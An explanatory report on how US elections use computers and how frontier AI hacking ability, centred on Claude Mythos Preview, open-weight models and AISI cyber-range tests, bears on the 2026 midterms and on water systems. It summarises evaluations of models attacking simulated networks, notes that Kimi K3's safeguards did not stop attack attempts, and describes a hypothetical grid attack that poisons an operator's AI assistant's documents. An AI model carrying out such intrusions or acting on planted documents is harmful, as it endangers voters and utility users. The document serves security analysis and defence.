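# AI hacking capabilities, model releases and the security of elections

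## How elections use computers, and what a model release changes

The United States holds midterm elections on 3 November 2026 for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. States write most of the rules, and counties, cities and towns do most of the work, with no national body in charge. The Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), which summarizes a federal survey of election offices, reports 6,461 such jurisdictions for the 2024 general election, with 95,815 voting locations and 772,433 poll workers. Almost all of these jurisdictions use computers for some part of their elections, and some of those computers are far easier to reach from outside than others.

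That difference matters more now because some general-purpose AI models have become good at finding flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet because the people who could write one don't know about it, so even a county that installs every update promptly still has the flaw. When a fix for an older flaw has been published, a county remains exposed until it installs the fix, which can take days or years. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether releasing one makes an election less safe depends first on what an attacker could reach.

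### From registration to certification

Voting starts with the voter registration database, the state's electronic list of people entitled to vote. A 2002 federal law required every state to keep such a list centrally. In most states, the state office holds a single database and counties enter their records in it, while in others the counties keep their own lists and send copies to the state. The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018), a study by a committee of election and computing experts, found that these databases often connect, directly or indirectly, to the internet or to state networks. Such connections are probably unavoidable, since motor vehicle offices send in new registrations and voters change their addresses through web portals. The committee thought the portals were a weak point even where the database itself was well protected, because in some states public records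 contain everything a person needs to change someone else's registration.

If the voter list is wrong, people can still vote by provisional ballot. A voter whose name is missing votes after signing a statement of eligibility, and officials set the ballot aside until they have checked whether the voter is eligible. All but four states reported offering provisional ballots in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)*.

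At the polling place, a worker looks the voter up in a pollbook, which is either a printed list or a tablet or laptop. The Election Assistance Commission's *Electronic Poll Books (EPBs) Usage* (2025) reports that 41.6 percent of jurisdictions used electronic pollbooks in 2024 and 58.4 percent used paper. (The commission's data brief gives 39.9 percent for electronic pollbooks in the same election.) Both figures for electronic pollbooks probably understate the share of voters checked in with them, because large jurisdictions adopted the devices first. In 2016, according to the National Academies, fewer than a fifth of jurisdictions had them, but those jurisdictions checked in close to half of voters. Nineteen states and territories, including Arizona, Georgia, Michigan and Nevada, use only electronic pollbooks. One manufacturer, KNOWiNK, accounts for 61 percent of reported use, so a single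 flaw in its product could affect many counties at once.

Some electronic pollbooks carry their own copy of the voter list, while others query the state database over the internet. Counties that let people vote at any center need the live connection, or a voter could cast ballots at two centers. The fallbacks are a printed list and provisional ballots, and how well they work depends on preparation. The National Academies warned that where a pollbook relies on a remote database and has no offline backup, an attack that only floods the connection with traffic could halt voting. A polling place that had to give everyone a provisional ballot would stay open, but lines would be long and some people would leave.

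A different class of machine, the voting system, records and counts votes using certified equipment and software. Most Americans vote on paper, which they mark by hand or with a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints their choices. A scanner then reads the paper. In 2024, 90.5 percent of jurisdictions used ballot-marking devices, 86.4 percent used scanners and 21 percent counted at least some ballots by hand. Only 1.2 percent still had machines that store votes electronically and leave no paper record.

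Voting machines are normally offline. Section 19205 of California's Elections Code forbids connecting them to the internet, "directly or indirectly, at any time", and bans wireless and modem transmission. The newest federal guidelines, version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), also bar the voting system from external connections. The pollbook, however, is linked to the registration database and the internet in slides that the Election Assistance Commission (2020) showed at a public hearing. The Commission's *Dispelling Misinformation about VVSG 2.0* explains that a voting machine may still contain a wireless chip, since ordinary components often do, provided that the manufacturer has removed the software and cut the power the chip needs to work.

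The guidelines on keeping voting machines offline are voluntary and apply only to machines certified under them, so older equipment remains under older rules. Some states have also allowed machines to send early totals by cellular modem. In an undated HeraldNet article, *Are wireless voting machines vulnerable?*, a Florida official says that these machines do not connect to the internet and that they encrypt what they send. Researchers reply in the article that cellular networks and the internet increasingly overlap. Even an offline machine has to take in files prepared on another computer, so isolation lowers the risk without removing it.

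Paper is the strongest fallback in the election process. The Election Assistance Commission (2025) found that more than 98 percent of jurisdictions use equipment that marks a paper ballot or an auditable paper record. In 2016, a quarter of all votes went through paperless systems, according to *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Officials can recount paper by hand, and 40 states and territories audit the machine count after an election. Seventeen of them use a risk-limiting audit, which checks randomly drawn ballots and has a set minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. But paper only helps if it records the choices the voter meant to make. The National Academies noted that some ballot-marking devices print only abbreviated selections, which few voters could check without notes.

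On election night, local offices send their totals to the state, which posts them on its website and passes them to the media. This step is online by design, and the totals have no legal force. Officials then conduct the canvass, comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters and adding the valid mail, military and provisional ballots that took longer to process. Most states then require an audit, and finally a board or an elected official certifies the result as a true account of the votes. The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026) describes this order and warns that some places vary it. Hacking the results page would therefore not change the official result, which officials compile from local returns and ballots.

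### What an attacker might want

Changing votes is the aim people usually have in mind and the hardest to achieve. An attacker would have to reach machines that are mostly offline, in enough places to affect the result, and a count of the paper records would still show the original choices.

Stopping people from voting looks easier, because the systems involved are the ones connected to networks. An attacker could delete names from the voter rolls, change addresses so that mail ballots go to the wrong place, or take pollbooks offline. The National Academies expected that officials would probably detect widespread disruption of this kind, but detecting it on election day would not restore the voting hours already lost. They also pointed out that an attacker could shift a result without altering any ballots by targeting areas that favor one party.

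Stealing voter registration data does not immediately affect an election. Russian actors got into the registration databases of two states before the 2016 election, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that they had altered or deleted anything, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration*. The committee worried that the stolen data could be used later. Driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers can be used for identity theft, and the National Academies added that a thief could use them to request absentee ballots in other people's names.

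The last aim is to create doubt, which an attacker can do without altering any votes. Suppose a state's results page shows the wrong candidate ahead for forty minutes on election night, then corrects itself. Every ballot is intact and the canvass will produce the right count, but millions of people have seen the lead change, and the losing side has a screenshot. In the article that HeraldNet carried, researchers made much the same point about modems, saying that interference with early totals could feed mistrust even after officials had corrected them. A real theft of voter data would also create doubt if the thief published a sample and claimed to have changed the rest. A false claim of a hack might do so without any intrusion. In IT Brew's *Election systems security presents challenges and opportunities* (2026), Bobby Ford of the security company Doppel said he could sow doubt with a faked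 recording of a candidate, without entering any system. He sells protection against such fakes, so his claim should be discounted somewhat, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Doubts about a result are also hard to answer quickly because legitimate vote totals change during the count. *Election Night Results Are Unofficial* (2024), a poster from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells voters that unofficial results normally change as officials count every valid ballot. In every close race, anyone who wants to claim a hack can point to those changes. Paper records can settle the dispute, but only after someone has examined them, and by then some people will have made up their minds.

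### The calendar for 3 November 2026

The first fixed date was 5 August, 90 days before the election, by which the U.S. Code requires states to finish their systematic removals of ineligible voters. The Texas Secretary of State's notice to counties, *Voter Registration List Maintenance* (2026), gives that date and lists the exceptions. Registrars may still remove people who ask to cancel, who have died, or who have lost the vote through a felony conviction or a finding of mental incapacity. New registrations continue. The rule should also make tampering easier to spot, because few lawful processes would remove a large batch of names in October. How much easier depends on which removals the rule bans, and Michigan Public's *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (2026) reports that Republicans are pressing for a new reading of it.

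The second date was 19 September, 45 days before the election. Another section of the U.S. Code requires states, with some exceptions, to send ballots by then to military and overseas voters who have already requested them. The Kansas Secretary of State's *2026 General Election Dates* confirms the date. An official who learns of a serious flaw in late September has to deal with it while ballots are already in the mail.

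States follow different schedules after election day. In Nevada, counties report to the state by 13 November and the secretary of state canvasses the vote with justices of the state supreme court on 24 November, according to Protect Democracy's *2026 Nevada Certification Guide* (2026), which cites the statutes. Vote Idaho's *State Canvass*, from that state's official calendar, also gives 24 November. The most convenient nationwide list is from MultiState, a consultancy that checked each deadline against current law. Dates below that rely only on MultiState are calculated from its day counts and calendar rules.

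| State | Last day for state certification | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 5 November | MultiState |
| Florida | 17 November | MultiState |
| Georgia | 20 November | MultiState |
| Arizona | 23 November | MultiState |
| Nevada | 24 November | Protect Democracy |
| Idaho | 24 November | Vote Idaho |
| Kansas | 1 December | Kansas Secretary of State |
| Virginia | 7 December | MultiState |
| California | 11 December | MultiState |
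| Michigan | 13 December | MultiState |
| New York | 15 December | MultiState |
| Pennsylvania | none | MultiState |

MultiState counts 41 states with a hard deadline for official results, and Ballotpedia's *Three states have changed election canvassing deadlines in 2026* (2026) counts 42. The gap between the first unofficial totals and an official result runs from two days to six weeks, and longer where no deadline applies. This period is useful to someone who wants to cast doubt on the result. Local officials have sometimes tried to withhold certification, but MultiState found no modern case in which they succeeded. Either courts ordered them to certify, or they relented first.

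### One model, several release dates

A model becomes available in stages, and each stage matters to different people, so its release does not fit on this calendar as a single entry.

A new AI model exists first inside the company that trained it. Employees use and test it, and outsiders may test it too. This testing is called pre-release assessment. The public often learns of this stage only afterwards. But the model already has its hacking capabilities, and they could spread outside the company through theft of the model or an accident in testing.

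If the developer chooses a staged release, the next step is selected access, which means giving the model, or its riskier functions, to chosen users before the public or instead of it. This is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos model, which it judged too capable at finding vulnerabilities for a public release. It offered the model to technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure so that they could look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. How much this helps elections depends on who gets access. When a large software firm repairs its operating system, every county that installs the update benefits, but a small pollbook vendor without access gains nothing directly. The Brennan Center urged Anthropic to consider extending the scheme to any software that elections depend on.

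A general release lets anyone with an account use the model. The developer still runs it on its own computers, so it can make the model refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and block users. The developer gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. People can then run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

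The last date is the day another developer publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. After that, the first company's restrictions protect much less. The Brennan Center reports a belief among experts that it is only a matter of time before tools advertising abilities like those of Mythos are widely available. That may well be right, but the forecast has no date, so a county clerk cannot use it to judge whether to expect the problem in 2026 or 2028.

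How much AI hacking capabilities change election security is disputed. The Brennan Center calls AI-assisted attacks a difference "in degree — not in kind", and notes that some security experts with access to Mythos thought a human researcher could have found the same flaws. That view seems correct for fallbacks such as paper ballots, which are equally good evidence whether a person or a model found the flaw in the scanner. For connected systems, however, the difference in degree is most of the problem, because more people could attempt attacks that once took a government's resources, and thousands of offices must each install the fixes. In the center's 2026 survey, 75 percent of local election officials said that their state or local government had not made up for federal cuts in security support.

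## Claude Mythos Preview: from test results to attacks on infrastructure

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 210 days before the midterms, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability comes from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

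The page gives three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, was in a line of code that automated testing had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic says the model did nearly all of this kind of work without human steering.

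Maintainers had fixed all three flaws by the time Anthropic described them, so other experts can check them. The thousands of other flaws were much harder to check in April. For many that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that hides a document's contents but lets the company prove later that it already had the document. Anthropic sells the model, so some caution about its account is reasonable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper on countries' dependence on foreign AI, suggests that some announcements of dangerous models are part of a competition for attention and investment.

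Anthropic withheld the model because it could not reliably let defenders use it while stopping attackers. A request to find holes in a network looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. The company planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had still not developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the company feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

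### Project Glasswing and the missing election offices

Anthropic called its early-access scheme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

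By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them to the people responsible and releasing fixes. On 2 June, the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications.

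No organization on the published list runs elections or makes election equipment. In *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*, Whelan (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic invited no election body or election technology vendor and had not explained why. Whelan advises the organization CaraDem and leads its project on technology for trusted elections. Her claim is true of the named partners but unconfirmed for the rest, because Anthropic has published neither the 40-odd names from April nor the 150 from June. Many of the June group are vendors whose code governments rely on, and an election supplier could be among them. However, neither Anthropic nor such a supplier would have an obvious reason to keep its inclusion secret, so Whelan is probably right.

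Her explanation is that elections bring an AI company few customers and little revenue. That is a plausible guess, but Anthropic's selection rule could have produced the same outcome. Anthropic estimated that for most partners in the June group, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A firm that sells pollbook software to a few hundred counties meets that test only if the count includes everyone who has to accept the result of a national election.

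The Brennan Center and *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, an election-science newsletter written soon after the launch, had both asked for Project Glasswing to be extended to software that elections depend on. Neither *Expanding Project Glasswing* nor the project's main page, which Anthropic updated on 6 October, mentions elections. The October update comes closest to a response, although Anthropic does not present it as one. It opens an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include the company's most capable models. An election vendor's security team can therefore apply without waiting for an invitation. But the program opened 28 days before the election, so a vendor that finds a serious flaw in its own product has little time to write a fix, test it and get it to every county.

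Election offices still gain indirectly when Apple, Google or Microsoft repairs an operating system that pollbooks run on. But the partners had no particular reason to examine code that only elections use, such as the pollbook application itself or a state's registration portal. The scheme also gives election offices more updates to install, and each published fix gives attackers a clue about what was wrong with the old version. An office that installs updates promptly is safer than it was in March, but one that can't keep up may be worse off.

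### Inside AISI's test network

The best outside evidence on the model comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which it has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence.

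AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To get there, it must survey the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and take a program apart to learn how it works. The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates, based on specialists' judgment, that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole route. It does not report timing anyone from start to finish.

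In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

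Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent (95 percent confidence interval). If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance almost one time in five. The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

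AISI also tracks a longer-term trend, using tasks from its collection of smaller challenges. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by a little under three in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the figure by almost six in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend.

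It is hard to tell how far above the trend Mythos Preview is, because the test has too few difficult tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI has human timings for just over a third of its tasks and only a few for the longest ones. It also does not know whether the two models' results reflect a one-time jump or a faster trend. Either way, results from 2025 are a poor guide to what an attacker could do in November 2026.

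### What the range leaves out

AISI acknowledges that its ranges differ from real networks. Some of the differences make the model look more dangerous than it is, and others make it look less dangerous.

| Missing from the range | Effect on the result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who watch and respond | Overstates the danger | Nobody removes the intruder or closes the route |
| A penalty for setting off alerts | Overstates | A noisy attack scores as well as a quiet one |
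| The initial break-in | Overstates | Every attempt begins with access to the network |
| Unknown targets | Overstates | The builders included a route that works, while a real network may have none the model can find |
| The size and disorder of real networks | Unclear | More machines mean more weak points but also more to search |
| Human help | Understates | A skilled attacker can step in where the model gets stuck |
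| A larger computing budget | Understates | AISI stopped each attempt at a fixed limit while scores were still rising |
| A choice among many targets | Understates | An attacker can try thousands of offices and keep the weakest |

Detection probably matters most. In the range, a model can fail without consequence and try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83 percent chance that at least one works. On a monitored network, the first clumsy attempt may set off an alarm, and the defenders can then shut the attacker out before the second. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But detection requires someone to check the alerts, and many local election offices have no security staff of their own.

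Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can choose among many targets. Suppose a model could break into one county office in a hundred (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real rate) and each try cost $85, roughly AISI's figure for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who tried 1,000 offices would spend $85,000 and get into about ten. That would suit someone who wants to create doubt, because any ten counties will do, but it would be useless to someone who needs to break into a particular state's database. The attacker would also leave traces in up to 990 other offices, which makes an early warning more likely if those offices report what they see.

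AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A small county's office network may well belong to the first group. Whether an attacker could reach anything important to an election from that network depends on how the county and the state have connected their systems.

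### From office networks to water and power

Elections also depend on services that election officials don't control. A polling place without electricity can't run its scanners or recharge its pollbooks, and a flooded building may have to close. The machines that run pumps, valves and electrical switches are called operational technology. An attacker who has taken over an office computer can read its files, but one who has reached a water plant's controller still has to know what the controller does before making the plant behave in a particular way.

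*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 sources on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, including energy and water. It concluded that some AI-assisted techniques developed for office networks may also work on industrial ones, and that AI makes such attacks easier but does not remove the need to know the industrial protocols, the physical process and the engineering of the particular site. The evidence was strongest for attacks in which AI assists people or acts partly on its own, and weaker for attacks in which a model compromises infrastructure entirely by itself.

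The review's search for sources ended in January 2026, three months before Mythos Preview, so the "Cooling Tower" result is newer evidence. In April the model got stuck in the part of that range that resembles an ordinary office network, so its failure was almost no evidence of how well it could handle industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in May, which showed that a model can get through both parts of at least one simulated plant. This somewhat weakens the review's caution about independent attacks. The review's point about site knowledge still applies, because AISI built the plant with a route through it, while a real utility's equipment may be decades old and wired in ways that only its engineers understand.

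Thapa and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack on a power grid that avoids the controllers. The grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and maintenance records. An attacker alters one of those documents, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The attack requires no breakthrough in hacking, but the utility must rely on such an assistant under time pressure. Thapa and colleagues do not report a real case.

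Attackers hit US water infrastructure in the last week of July 2026. On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the attackers were targeting controllers that water and wastewater utilities had left reachable from the internet. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, reports that the attacks disrupted facilities in at least seven states and affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so the utilities could no longer monitor or operate their equipment through them. Some utilities reported flooding and a loss of water pressure. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) also reports the FBI's warning that low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

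CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Some communities had to boil their water, and some utilities ran their plants by hand for a sustained period. Three weeks after the warning, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reported that suspicion had fallen on groups linked to Iran. At the end of July, investigators had not reached a firm conclusion and were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity.

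There is no public evidence that AI played any part in the attacks. The accounts of the FBI and EPA warning describe no use of AI, and neither does the CISA description quoted by TechRadar. Whelan mentions the attack in the first line of her article on AI and elections but doesn't claim that AI was involved. The attackers didn't need AI, since they found devices that anyone could reach and locked the owners out. Mythos Preview is especially unlikely to have been used, because a state intelligence center in Minnesota linked the attacks to a campaign that CISA had already described in April, the same month Anthropic announced the model and gave it only to chosen partners. An attacker could still have asked a chatbot to help write a script without leaving any sign of it on the devices.

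The July attackers also avoided most of the difficulty that the review describes. Locking an operator out of a controller takes far less knowledge than making a plant do something specific. An attacker who wanted to cut off water or power in a chosen county on a chosen morning would need to know which equipment serves that county and how it responds, while one willing to cause trouble in any town with an exposed controller would only need to find the controllers. AI could help the second kind of attacker search faster and attempt more break-ins at once. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly say that AI-assisted campaigns up to mid-2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates.

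Defending against a repeat in November therefore depends little on access to a frontier model. CISA told utilities to take their controllers off the public internet. The FBI and EPA told them to keep the ability to run their plants by hand, which is a backup for a water system in roughly the way paper ballots are for a vote count. Glasswing's June expansion to water and power companies addresses unknown flaws in the software that many utilities share, which is a different problem.

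### How much time withholding buys

How much time Anthropic's decision gained depends mainly on how soon an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models from US companies. It put them 4 to 7 months behind, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

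A lag of four to seven months from 7 April 2026 would end between 7 August and 7 November, which is four days after the election. On this estimate, an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview at almost any time in the last three months of the campaign, or just after the election.

The two ends of the range come from different tests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. An attack on an election office looks more like the network tests than the short tasks, so November is the better guess. However, AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks and many short tasks.

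Both dates are extrapolations. AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed models released up to February 2026, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, and it warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. If the jump depended on something that other developers can't quickly copy, the lag will be longer this time. The starting date is also debatable, because Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, while AISI received the version that completed both ranges only later. If the count starts in May, the window moves to September through December.

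Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed confirms that it later released them. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps and completed the range six or seven times in ten.

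Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16 and short of the 22 that Mythos Preview averaged in April. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so on this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind, which fits AISI's estimated range. In April, AISI's main finding was that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks without help after gaining access. In July, 107 days later, the two institutes came to nearly the same conclusion about Kimi K3, adding that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3's single completion matters because anyone can now run a model that sometimes does what no model had done before April. It fails much more often than Mythos Preview, but that may not matter to an attacker who can retry cheaply.

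Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any command on the target machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. An attacker would use this skill against a county that has not installed a published fix, so the gap is reassuring. It is less reassuring for counties with old or obscure software, because a modern browser engine is among the better-defended targets. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so Kimi K3 was not compared with the versions available to the public.

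GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, is still six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 was out by early October, so its score matches those of closed models from early spring at the latest, before Mythos Preview. If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between 7 October and 7 November. Anthropic's forecast is later. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so December 2026 at the earliest.

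On this evidence, withholding the model probably kept an open-weight equivalent out of circulation until shortly before the election, and perhaps until after it. But closed competitors arrived much sooner, which reduced the benefit. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" within weeks. By the summer, AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed the range. From then on, protection depended mainly on how well those models' safeguards worked, and much less on Anthropic's decision in April.

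All of these dates are for publicly available models. A government could have a comparable model that it has never announced, and *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI* argues that election officials should assume that adversaries already have one and will use it in 2026. That assumption is sensible for planning, since it requires little of an election office beyond the updates and backups it needs anyway, but it has less support as a statement of fact. CAISI's comparison of US and Chinese models since early 2025, reported by The Decoder, shows both improving and the Chinese models still behind, but it covers only models that CAISI could test.

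## Voter registration databases: the 2016 Illinois breach and the risk now

A state's voter registration database has to take in information from the public, so an attacker can reach it more easily than a ballot scanner. Hackers got into Illinois's database in June 2016, more than four months before the presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) gives the fullest account, drawing on state testimony and federal briefings. It is detailed enough to show which parts of the attack a current AI model would have made easier.

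### Nineteen days in Illinois

Illinois let people register to vote online and check the status of their applications on a public web page. The attackers got in through that page rather than the firewalls, according to a notice from the state's election board in Capitol Fax's *“Foreign” hack attack on state voter registration site* (2016). They used SQL injection, which means entering database commands in a field meant for ordinary information. A website that doesn't check what people enter passes the commands to the database, which runs them. Programmers had known about this type of flaw, and how to prevent it, for well over a decade.

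Staff at the Illinois State Board of Elections discovered the 2016 breach because the intruders' queries slowed the system down. The first malicious queries arrived on 23 June, but for 19 days there were too few for anyone to notice. On 12 July the volume jumped and the database server's processor usage rose to 100 percent for no apparent reason. According to the board's *Illinois Voter Registration System Database Breach Report*, staff searched the server logs, found the same queries repeating rapidly on the application page, and changed the code to fix the vulnerability. A day later they took the website and the database offline. Older logs showed that the intrusion had begun in June.

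Attempts to get back in continued for another month at five per second, or 432,000 a day. The firewall blocked them, and they stopped abruptly on 12 August.

Published figures for the number of voters affected range from 76,000 to 500,000. The blogger Dissent (2016), in *Illinois, Arizona election officials report voter registration database intrusions*, relayed the state election board's first public estimate of fewer than 200,000. Three years later the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote "up to 200,000", apparently relying on a newspaper story from the week of that estimate. By then the board had analyzed the breach, found that about 90,000 records were accessed, and contacted nearly 76,000 voters as possible victims. SC Magazine's *Who's In Charge* attributes the figure of 500,000 to initial reports. The board's 90,000 seems the best of these figures because it came from an examination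 of the breach. The committee put the whole database at 14 million voters, which is more than the population of Illinois, so that total presumably includes old registrations. On these numbers the attackers accessed about 0.6 percent of the records.

Each record held a name, address, date of birth, partial Social Security number, and driver's license or state identification number. The board's lawyer said the attackers had not obtained signature images or voting histories and had not erased or changed any voter's file.

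The committee concluded that the attackers, whom federal agencies later identified as Russian, had been in a position to change or delete voter data, but it knew of no evidence that they did. It did not examine the Illinois server logs itself, so the finding depends largely on the state's own work. Homeland Security staff told the committee that the attackers "almost certainly could have done more" and that it was still unclear why they stopped. One possibility was that they wanted Americans to discover the break-in and lose confidence in the election. They don't seem to have been interested in particular voters. Sandvoss (2019), the board's executive director, said in *Testimony before the House Committee on Homeland Security* that the analysis had found no focus on any region or demographic group.

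The registration system was fully working again on 28 July, 35 days after the first malicious query. On the same timetable, a state whose breach began after 29 September 2026 would still be repairing its system on election day. A state facing an election could probably recover somewhat faster, because Illinois spent part of the 35 days adding new protections and had no election the following week.

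### What a current model could speed up

Finding a target took little effort even in 2016. Officials in one state told the committee that the scan of their systems had lasted less than a second. The Illinois attackers probably used ready-made tools too, judging by an FBI alert summarized in the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Hackers Downloaded Information from 200,000 voters in Illinois*. A model can't improve much on such a fast scan, but it could help interpret the results. Officials in another state said that the hackers had scanned an old website and irrelevant archives, though Homeland Security thought the sites were current. A model could sort thousands of such pages and pick out the few that lead to something valuable. The attacker would still have to decide which state or county to attack.

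A stronger model could help an attacker most with getting in. An ordinary scanner could detect the Illinois flaw, and the state now scans its public websites every week and has web application firewalls, so an attacker would need a flaw that the scanner misses. Claude Mythos Preview has found such flaws, but the three that Anthropic described in April were in programs with public source code. The code of a state's registration portal is usually private. An attacker has to learn how it works by sending requests, and each request can be logged. In August 2016 one computer tried SQL injection 1,500 times against a state that the committee calls State 10, whose firewall blocked the attack after a day. A model might need fewer attempts, but AISI's tests on small simulated networks don't show how many it would need.

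In Illinois the attackers hardly had to move through a network, because the public page led straight to the database. An attacker who starts in a county clerk's email account has further to go. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports CISA's warning that election systems are often accessible from general office networks, which lets an intruder move from one to the other. AISI's office range, which Mythos Preview sometimes completed, tests this movement more directly than any other stage of an attack. A model could save an attacker many hours at this stage, but it would still need a way into the network and a route from the clerk's office to the state database. Where the state limits what a county account can do, taking over that account may expose only one county's voters.

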